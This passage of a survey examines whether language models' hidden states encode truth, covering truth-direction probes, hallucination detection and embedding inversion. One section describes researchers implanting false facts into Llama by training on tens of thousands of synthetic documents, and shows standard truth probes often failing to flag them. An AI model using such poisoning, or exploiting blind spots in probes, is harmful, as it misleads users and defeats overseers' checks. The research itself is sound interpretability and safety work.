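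Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. If a fifth of the true sentences end in "China", about a fifth of the false ones do too. The city alone therefore gives no information about whether a sentence is true, and the country alone gives almost none, so telling true sentences from false ones depends on whether the two match. The template also rules out the differences in length and hedging that complicate TruthfulQA.

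This makes the sentences nearly pure within-frame errors, but they are easier than the Australian example because a randomly chosen country is often implausible. Few people would place Baghdad in China, whereas many believe Sydney is Australia's capital. The model also only reads these sentences rather than writing them.

To decide which hidden states to study, Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied hidden states, one at a time, from that run into the original run. If a copied state made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", it carried information that affected the answer. States had this effect at the city's name, at the end of the sentence, and just before the model gives its label. The state at the city's name probably holds only which city it is, and the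 state just before the label already holds the model's answer, so they looked for a representation of truth at the end of the sentence. In LLaMA-2-13B, they used the state at the full stop in layer 15.

They computed the truth direction by subtracting one average from another:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true sentences and μ⁻ that of the false ones. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. If two true sentences gave (4, 1) and (2, 3) and two false ones gave (1, 1) and (−1, 3), the averages would be (3, 2) and (0, 2), and their difference θ would be (3, 0). The second number drops out because it varies in the same way in both groups. In the city data, anything specific to Baghdad should largely drop out too, because Baghdad appears in both groups.

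To score a new sentence, subtract the overall average from its hidden state and multiply the result by θ. Ricco and colleagues' Fisher direction starts from the same difference but corrects it for the spread within each group. Marks and Tegmark apply that correction only when the test data resemble the training data. They prefer the plain difference to logistic regression for estimating the model's own truth direction, because logistic regression tilts its line away from that direction to avoid interference from other features.

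In the two larger models tested, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the directions transferred well to some very different subjects. One set of probes was trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding "smaller than" sentences. These probes classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy, which they could not have done using a shortcut based on number words.

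The probes might still have been detecting whether a sentence is likely to occur, since true sentences usually are. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text with no factual claim, which ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish words, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some data where likely endings are false. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Likelihood therefore can't explain all of the truth probes' success, although many truth probes also have trouble with negated sentences.

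Their last experiment tested whether the model uses the direction. They added θ to the hidden states at the end of false sentences about Spanish words and measured how far the model's labels moved toward "TRUE":

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". If D is 0.6 for true sentences, −0.4 for false ones and 0.45 for false ones after the shift, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model labels shifted false sentences just as it labels true ones. They also subtracted θ from true sentences. The results for LLaMA-2-13B were as follows.

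| Training data for the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City sentences and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A direction learned from statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's labels for Spanish words, which is strong evidence that the model uses it. Logistic regression classified the Spanish sentences about as accurately as the difference of averages did, but its direction had a much smaller effect on the model's labels. So a probe can be accurate without finding the direction the model relies on most.

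The third row weakens the case for this view, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, also moved many of the labels. Marks and Tegmark suggest the cause is the close correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish data, but they list the result as unexplained. They also can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe, because they used only uncontroversial statements. A probe would catch a popular mistake like "Sydney" only if it tracked truth rather than common belief.

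A result on TruthfulQA illustrates why their care over wording matters. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, gave three LLaMA-2 models each question followed by either a truthful or a false answer. The final hidden state moved further from its position at the end of the question when the answer was truthful. They interpret this as awareness of hallucination. But Marín found the same pattern in sentence embeddings, so short answers that echo the question could explain this result too.

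### Reading the state at the answer itself

Most of this early evidence comes from statements that researchers wrote. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied free-form answers generated by four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families on ten data sets. They labeled each answer as correct or wrong and trained linear probes on hidden states at different positions in the text.

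Earlier work usually took the state at the end of the response or the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues looked at the exact answer tokens, the part of a response that determines whether it is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that part is "Hartford". Another language model located these tokens automatically. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probes had these AUROCs:

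| Position of the hidden state | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama 3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The gain over the last token was large for Mistral and small for Llama. Both gains were larger on a set of math problems, where the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for Mistral and from 0.82 to 0.95 for Llama. An error in one detail is evidently easiest to detect at that detail, so a researcher who looks only at the end of a response may underestimate how much information the hidden states contain.

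In the first row, a probe scores 0.76 or 0.77 before the model has written anything. At that point it is probably detecting hard questions, and some of the 0.85 may also reflect question difficulty.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose the one it scored highest. Because the probe compared answers to the same question, difficulty played no part. When Mistral-7b-instruct mostly answered correctly, the probe barely improved accuracy. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some other types of question, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the correct one at least once. For example, a model asked for Australia's capital might answer "Sydney" in 20 samples and "Canberra" in three. A majority vote or a method that looks for the tightest cluster would pick "Sydney". In such cases the probe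 often picked the correct answer, so the hidden states contained a signal favoring that answer that the model's usual output did not show.

The test can't help with questions where the correct answer never appears among the 30. Another of their results suggests that repeated mistakes are hard to recognize in general. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden state of a single answer, how the model would behave over the 30 samples. The probes' AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for identifying questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for questions that repeatedly produced the same wrong answer.

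Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred poorly between tasks that call for different skills. They conclude that models encode several kinds of truthfulness rather than one general signal for truth.

### Measuring what a model knows but does not write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a measurement. For one question, they take every possible pair of a correct and a wrong answer:

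knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

This measure is the AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. External knowledge is measured using scores based on the model's output token probabilities, while scores for internal knowledge can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

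One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B, a model developed by Google:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
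| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually write "BMW", a within-frame error, probably because it has learned a strong link between "B58" and the engine. The probe still ranks both correct answers highest. But all its scores are below 0.5, so a detector with the usual threshold would reject even the correct answers. A working detector would need a threshold that holds across questions.

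The main experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered roughly 1,700 test questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. The researchers left out capitals because there are only about 200, which makes guessing too easy. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the correct answer if it was missing. A larger language model marked the answers, with more than 99% accuracy in a human check.

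For each of 2,000 questions, the probe's training data included the model's most likely answer, which was correct, and a wrong answer sampled from the same model. Because every question had both, question difficulty couldn't separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. The training data also excluded the people, products and works in the test questions.

The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores for every model and every type of question. The relative gap between the probe and the best external score averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% overall. For example, the gap would be 40% if the best external score put 50% of pairs in the right order and the probe put 70%. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, which has about four times as many parameters, the gap was 12.5%. The gap varies so much between models that the average is a poor guide to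 any particular one.

They also trained surface baselines, classifiers that see only the text, on the same question-and-answer pairs. Half of the answers were correct, and the baselines that used word counts or averaged word vectors scored 49–51%, no better than guessing. The probe scored 64.0%. Wording and memorized facts therefore don't explain its success, but it still misclassified 36% of the answers, which is far from reliable.

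In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. This is hard to explain as an effect of likelihood. The probe could have learned likelihood from its training data, where the correct answers were the ones the model was most likely to write, but it would then have ranked the wrong answer "BMW" above the correct answer "Volvo Buses".

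The practical benefit was smaller. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 candidates raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe missed many correct answers. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external scores, so using the output better might close some of the gap. Villuri and colleagues found a case in which the difference between the scores for YES and NO already ranked answers well and only the threshold was wrong. However, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) finds that a model's own states have an advantage of about 5% over other models' states in predicting whether it will answer factual questions correctly. This advantage appears only where the predictions disagree, and not in mathematics.

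### The model has to know the fact

All of this evidence concerns facts that a model has probably learned. Burns and colleagues require that a model be able to evaluate whether the input is true and that it actually do so as it processes the text. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were very likely to understand. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions the model could answer, because they expect the hidden states to be of little use for questions it can't.

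The view therefore doesn't imply that every wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for Australia's capital, is detectable. If a model has learned that the capital is Canberra but happens to sample "Sydney", its hidden states should favor Canberra. If it never learned the capital, they may show only that it is guessing. That could be enough to flag the answer, but Gekhman and colleagues warn against treating such a signal as knowledge of the fact, since a model can encode that an answer is doubtful without having learned the right one.

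Strong models may satisfy the condition quite often. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the best ones have stored nearly all of them, and that most of their errors are failures of recall. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looks for such facts by checking whether a model can complete the correct answer when given only its first token. Both papers judge knowledge by what the models write, so they support the view that models store more facts than they usually produce, but not that a probe can find those facts.

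The condition fails most seriously when a model has learned the wrong fact. If training has taught it to associate Australia's capital strongly with Sydney, the argument from next-token prediction gives no reason to expect its hidden states to mark "Sydney" as false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) bases its rival account on errors caused by such associations, and argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, even if the result is wrong.

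## The view that hidden states show recall of knowledge, not truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect recall. If they are right, a probe can detect an answer that the model has more or less made up, but will tend to miss one that comes from a strong link between the subject and the wrong detail.

### How a model retrieves a fact

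The argument builds on earlier work about correct answers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They describe three steps, the first of which is that feed-forward networks in the early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", then moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's hidden state and brings it to the prompt's last token. Cheang and colleagues instead describe the middle step as attention carrying information about the subject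 to the prompt's last token, and they measure this flow.

Geva and colleagues found these steps with a method called attention knockout. Attention gives each earlier position a weight that sets how much of its information reaches the last token. The researchers set some of these weights to zero over a few layers and measured how much the correct word's probability fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect in earlier layers. They observed the extraction step in about 70% of predictions.

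Errors can arise because the subject's state holds many attributes. For "Iron Man", the words that best matched this state in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The model has to use the relation to select one attribute, but it may instead produce another that is strongly linked to the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) separates what the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens each add to the score of a possible next word. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the subject's contribution alone ranked the correct sport first at one attention head, which is one of the parallel units in an attention component.

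Cheang and colleagues use the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which appear together in many texts. A model can use this link to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. The same link can produce "Chicago" for "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where the right answer is Honolulu. But the first answer is also wrong, because Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught law in Chicago, so the example works if "taught" replaces "studied".

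Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each city's score is the sum of what the subject and the relation add.

| Prompt | Chicago (subject + relation) | Honolulu (subject + relation) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack Obama taught in the city of" | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Chicago (correct) |
| "Barack Obama was born in the city of" | 6 + 0 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Chicago (wrong) |

The relation favors the right city in both rows, but in the second it is too weak to outweigh the link between Obama and Chicago. The error still shows in the scores in this example, because Chicago leads by 1 point instead of 3. Real errors may or may not show up this way.

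### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

To find out, Cheang and colleagues gave two models 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The Obama example was not among them. The researchers took each model's most likely answer and marked it correct or wrong.

They then sorted the wrong answers by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

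JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all possible next tokens. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of predictions have nothing in common. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80%, "Honolulu" 10% and everything else 10%, and blocking the subject changes these to 10%, 10% and 80%. The divergence is 0.45. If a model has no information about a woman called Brenda Johnston, it might give "Portland" a probability of 20% as her birthplace, and blocking her name might lower that to 15%. The divergence is then about 0.003.

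The threshold is the average divergence for correct answers. A wrong answer with a higher divergence is an associated hallucination, meaning the model produced it through a strong learned link with the subject. One with a lower divergence is an unassociated hallucination, meaning the model relied little on anything it had learned about the subject.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
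| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but the share is higher for better-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 1% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. In the most-viewed group, 14% were associated and 34% unassociated, so associated hallucinations made up nearly a third of the errors. People who mostly ask about famous subjects would therefore encounter them more often than the overall figure suggests.

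### What the hidden states contain

Cheang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt within each group. In LLaMA's early layers, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9 in every group. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. The researchers propose that information about a particular subject pushes the states apart, and that when a model retrieves little about the subject, the states stay close because the prompts share a template.

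Two groups can be equally spread out and still lie in different places, so the researchers also computed the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The coefficient was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated ones. The near-zero score doesn't rule out a working probe, because groups that overlap in almost every direction may still differ along one.

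As a more direct test, Cheang and colleagues trained probes for each type of error on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, then tested them on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits. They also tested detectors that don't use hidden states on the same two comparisons. The AUROCs for LLaMA were as follows.

| Detector | Associated vs. correct | Unassociated vs. correct |
|---|---|---|
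| Probe on the last token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention weights | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which don't come from the model's computation, detect unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87, so much of the probe's 0.93 may come from recognizing obscure people. For associated hallucinations, neither page views nor the answer's probability does better than guessing.

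### Weak trace or no trace?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that associated hallucinations largely overlap with correct answers, but the last token's state holds some information that separates the two groups. The AUROC is 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), and the corresponding score for Mistral, 0.63, is also clearly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

The probe is still too inaccurate to be a useful detector. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. At those rates, running it on all of LLaMA's correct answers and associated hallucinations would produce about 845 correct flags and 1,125 false alarms.

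The average also doesn't show how the signal is distributed. A score of 0.69 could mean that every associated hallucination is weakly detectable. But a probe would also score 0.69 if 44% of these errors were as easy to detect as unassociated ones and the other 56% were impossible to detect, since 0.44 × 0.93 + 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.69. Gekhman and colleagues' question about the Volvo B58, where the probe ranked Volvo above BMW, could be one of the easy cases.

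A better probe might find more. This one reads the final layer, while the earlier truth probes did well in the middle layers. The analysis also centers on the last token of the prompt, before the model has written its answer. If the probe reads the same position, it misses the answer tokens, where Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal.

However, the sorting rule could have inflated the 0.69. By definition, every associated hallucination has a divergence above the average for correct answers. Suppose that half of the correct answers are also above that average. The other half then all depend less on the subject than any associated hallucination does. If the upper half can't be told apart from the associated hallucinations, a detector that treats strong dependence on the subject as a sign of error would reach an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, without any information about truth.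 This probably explains only a small part of the result, because the probe on attention weights should detect such a cue most easily and it scored just 0.58. Comparing associated hallucinations with correct answers of equal divergence would show whether the sorting rule inflated the score.

The same rule makes unassociated hallucinations easier to detect. They all fall below the average, so under the same assumption a detector that treats weak dependence as a sign of error would also score 0.75.

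Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers and associated hallucinations unsurprisingly have similar attention patterns, because they sorted by attention. As an independent check, they corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token. This changed the predictions strongly for both groups and much less for unassociated hallucinations. But the check on the subject is not very independent, because a corrupted subject state can affect the answer only through attention, which they had already measured for the sorting. The page-view results are better evidence because they collected those numbers without intervening in the model.

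Refusal training gave a similar result. The researchers trained LLaMA to decline the questions behind 1,000 wrong answers while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The model refused 82% of new questions of the same type after training on unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% after training on associated ones. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the questions behind associated ones and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so what it had learned did not distinguish between those two groups.

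### Evidence from other ways of sorting

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled how strongly surnames were linked to other attributes in the training data, instead of sorting errors afterward. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small language models on half of the profiles. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ; otherwise the researchers drew the attribute at random. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0 but got sharply worse as it rose. At 0.9 most of them failed, including those based on token probabilities and on hidden states. The researchers varied only the strength of the link, so the stronger link must have caused the decline.

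They found the same trend in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Here they estimated the strength of a link from Wikipedia:

overlap = articles that mention both question and answer entities / articles that mention either

If 100 articles mention the subject of a question, 50 mention the model's answer and 30 mention both, the overlap is 30 of the 120 articles that mention either, or 0.25. For questions with the highest overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

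Wang and colleagues also proved a related result for a simplified learner called kernel regression. Where a pattern holds 99% of the time, a learner that generalizes well gives new cases a confidence close to 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Any fixed threshold below 0.98 therefore fails to filter out the exceptions. The theorem applies to the learner's confidence and doesn't settle whether a probe on hidden states could do better.

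Unlike the Obama example, the surname experiment involves people the model has learned nothing about, and the model guesses their birthplaces from their surnames. The experiment therefore supports the broad claim that learned links make errors hard to detect, but it doesn't test links between a specific subject and a wrong detail.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) interpret hidden states more favorably in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They trained truth probes on 12 models and four sets of questions, then blocked attention from the key words of each question. They measured the effect on the probe's verdict, whereas Cheang and colleagues measured the effect on the model's answer. The verdicts that flipped tended to concern well-known subjects and questions the model answered correctly. Others hardly changed, even when the probe was applied to the answer without the question. They infer that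 the signal comes from the question when the model has learned the fact, and from the answer alone when it hasn't. Detectors that treat the two cases separately improved AUROC by up to 10%.

They also replaced the subject of questions that the model had answered correctly. For example, "Columbia" is the right answer for the capital of South Carolina but wrong for Nevada. The swap flipped the probe's prediction much more often in the group that depended on the question, which shows that the probe reacts to a mismatch between question and answer. However, Columbia has no strong link with Nevada, so a probe that measured only the strength of the link would react the same way. Separating truth from association would require a wrong answer with a strong link to the subject, such as "Charleston" for South Carolina.

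### Training a model on false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately taught Llama 3.3 70B wrong facts about specific subjects, which none of these experiments did. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then trained a copy of Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. One of the false facts, a within-frame error, was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

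After training, the models generally acted on the false facts unless these were very implausible. The cake model, for instance, used 450°F in its recipes. Most models also defended the false facts through several rounds of argument with another model. Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a fact to the degree that it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true facts.

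To test the last of these, they trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to multiple-choice questions that paired the false fact with the original one. They counted how often the probe called the false answer true and the original answer false. This rate was high for most of the facts, and low mainly for the most absurd ones. A second kind of probe, trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods, did better.

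| Kind of false fact | Example | Standard truth probe | Probe trained to catch implanted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually called it true | Missed all |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually called it true | Missed 3 of 5 |
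| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually called it true | Caught most |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Called it true less often | Caught most |

The correct baking temperature stayed the same throughout and only the training changed, so the standard probe's output depends on what the model has learned, even when that is false. If a model had learned the claim that Australia's capital is Sydney, such a probe would probably label "Sydney" correct and "Canberra" incorrect. The first row of the table is weaker evidence than the next two, because the true events in that group were surprising and even the original model often favored the false versions.

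This result only partly fits the recall view. The model had learned the 350°F figure long before and presumably still linked it with cakes, yet the probe classified it as false. If hidden states showed only whether an answer comes from a learned link, the probe might have classified both temperatures as true. Its output seems to depend on which of the two learned answers the model currently favors.

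That matters because a model can produce an associated hallucination whether or not it has learned the right answer. A probe that follows what the model has accepted could catch the error if the model has learned the right answer, but not if it has learned the wrong one. Cheang and colleagues don't separate these cases, and a mixture of them could produce an intermediate score like 0.69.

But the standard probe may partly reflect what a model is ready to assert in the current context, which is less settled than belief. Slocum and colleagues could also make the probe err without training the model, by asserting the false fact in the instructions at the start of a conversation. Models that received only such instructions often abandoned the fact when challenged. In their summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues interpret a high error rate as a sign that a model genuinely believes the implanted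 fact, but that inference looks too strong for the standard probe.

Training can also shift a probe's readings on statements it was not meant to affect. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a smaller follow-up, ran truth probes on Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the smaller model, readings shifted for control statements that should have stayed the same. In the larger model, those readings were mostly stable, but the change from training did not always spread to related statements.

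The second kind of probe in the table tested more strictly whether any difference remains. Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 subjects they had not trained into it. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by flagging everything the model had learned from synthetic documents. The probes still caught most of the false facts, apart from the most plausible ones.

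Those successes may be weak evidence that probes can detect mistakes a model picks up from ordinary text. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than normal web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal or hypothetical something seems. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference in wording. Web pages that wrongly call Sydney Australia's capital usually do so in passing, without any sign that the claim is surprising.

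## Whether training on text can leave a trace of truth at all

If web pages that call Sydney the capital of Australia look like any other pages, it is hard to see how training on text could teach a model to tell the error from the truth. Researchers have proved several theorems for and against this possibility, but most are narrower than their papers' titles suggest.

### The detail usually survives

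A detector can find a wrong detail only if the vector still encodes it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to reconstruct texts from their sentence embeddings. Their program, Vec2Text, generates a text, embeds it, compares the result with the target embedding and revises the text to shrink the difference. After 50 rounds, with a search over several revisions in each, it recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly.

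Longer texts are harder to recover exactly. With an OpenAI encoder, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages of about 81. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names from 32-token clinical notes, although in one case it turned "Arntson" into "Arpson". Adding a little random noise to the embeddings cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original level but made search results only 2% worse. Recovering the exact wording evidently depends on small differences between vectors that hardly affect search.

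Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran the same method on newer commercial encoders, with only five rounds of revision. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones. They did not separately measure recovery of names and numbers, where within-frame errors usually lie. Vec2Text is also a language model trained on ordinary text, so it may favor the usual wording. Neither paper tests whether it recovers "Sydney" as reliably as "Canberra" from a sentence about Australia's capital.

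For hidden states there is a proof. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, show that in the usual left-to-right models, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. A function with this property, that different inputs always give different outputs, is called injective. Their argument has three steps:

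1. Take two prompts, such as one ending in "Canberra" and one ending in "Sydney", and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. Because every component of the model is smooth in a strong sense, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it.
2. One can choose weights by hand for which the distance is not zero. That rules out the first possibility.
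3. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a whole region into the thin set. Training therefore doesn't make the two states coincide.

The proof assumes random starting weights, smooth activation functions and a limit on prompt length. In a test on 100,000 prompts, which required about 5 billion comparisons, no two prompts produced the same final state in any model. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for counting two states as a match. The researchers also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error. But their algorithm needs the state at every position, and they have no efficient method that works from the last state alone.

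*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) qualifies the claim in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Many of a model's components map different vectors to the same output, so the model is invertible only if its inputs are sequences of tokens. This restriction doesn't matter for detecting errors in text.

### Why a surviving detail is not a detectable error

Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing," which is true of information about the text but not of information about the facts. Their theorem also covers an untrained model with random weights. Such a model has different hidden states for "Canberra" and "Sydney", but nothing in it indicates which city is Australia's capital.

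A detector therefore still needs either the fact itself or some feature that wrong answers share and correct ones lack.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way to make this precise. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, even if nobody can break the code. Usable information counts only what a limited observer can extract:

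usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the vector, Y is the label (correct or wrong) and V is the set of predictors the observer may use, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best predictor in V assigns to the true label given X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a predictor without X as input. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary Shannon information.

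Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for Australia and −1 for Turkey, and the second is 1 for Canberra and −1 for Ankara.

| Statement | Country | City | Country × city | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's capital is Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Turkey's capital is Ankara | −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Australia's capital is Ankara | 1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Turkey's capital is Canberra | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |

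Without the vector, an observer can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe on the first two numbers does no better, because whatever its weights, its scores for the two true statements add up to the same total as its scores for the two false ones. The usable information is therefore 0 bits, even though the two numbers determine the label. But if the model multiplies the numbers and stores the product, a linear probe can extract the full bit.

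Processing a vector cannot add Shannon information, but it can add usable information, as decrypting a message does. This makes Marks and Tegmark's city sentences a good test, because a linear probe can succeed on them only if the model has already computed whether the city and the country match. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a vector adds beyond another source, such as the visible text.

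Usable information is an average, so a probe can still mislead in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives a version for single examples, which can be negative. If a probe assigns the wrong answer "Sydney" a 90% chance of being correct, it assigns only 10% to the true label, "incorrect", while an observer who ignores the vector assigns it 50%. The usable information for that example is log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits, so the observer would have done better without the probe.

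### Three arguments against a trace

The broadest objection is that text alone can't teach a model what words mean. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that this intention is about something outside language, so training a system only to predict text never gives it access to what the speaker intends.

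In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it has no idea what a stick or a bear is. Bender and Koller put the same question to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models handle such requests easily, although developers now train them on much more than plain text.

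Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't rule out a working probe. A probe needs only a regular difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong answers, and the octopus could learn from messages alone that "Canberra" usually follows "the capital of Australia is". Bender and Koller accept that models pick up a partial reflection of meaning. They also warn against confusing what a speaker means with what is true, since someone who calls Sydney the capital is easy to understand but mistaken.

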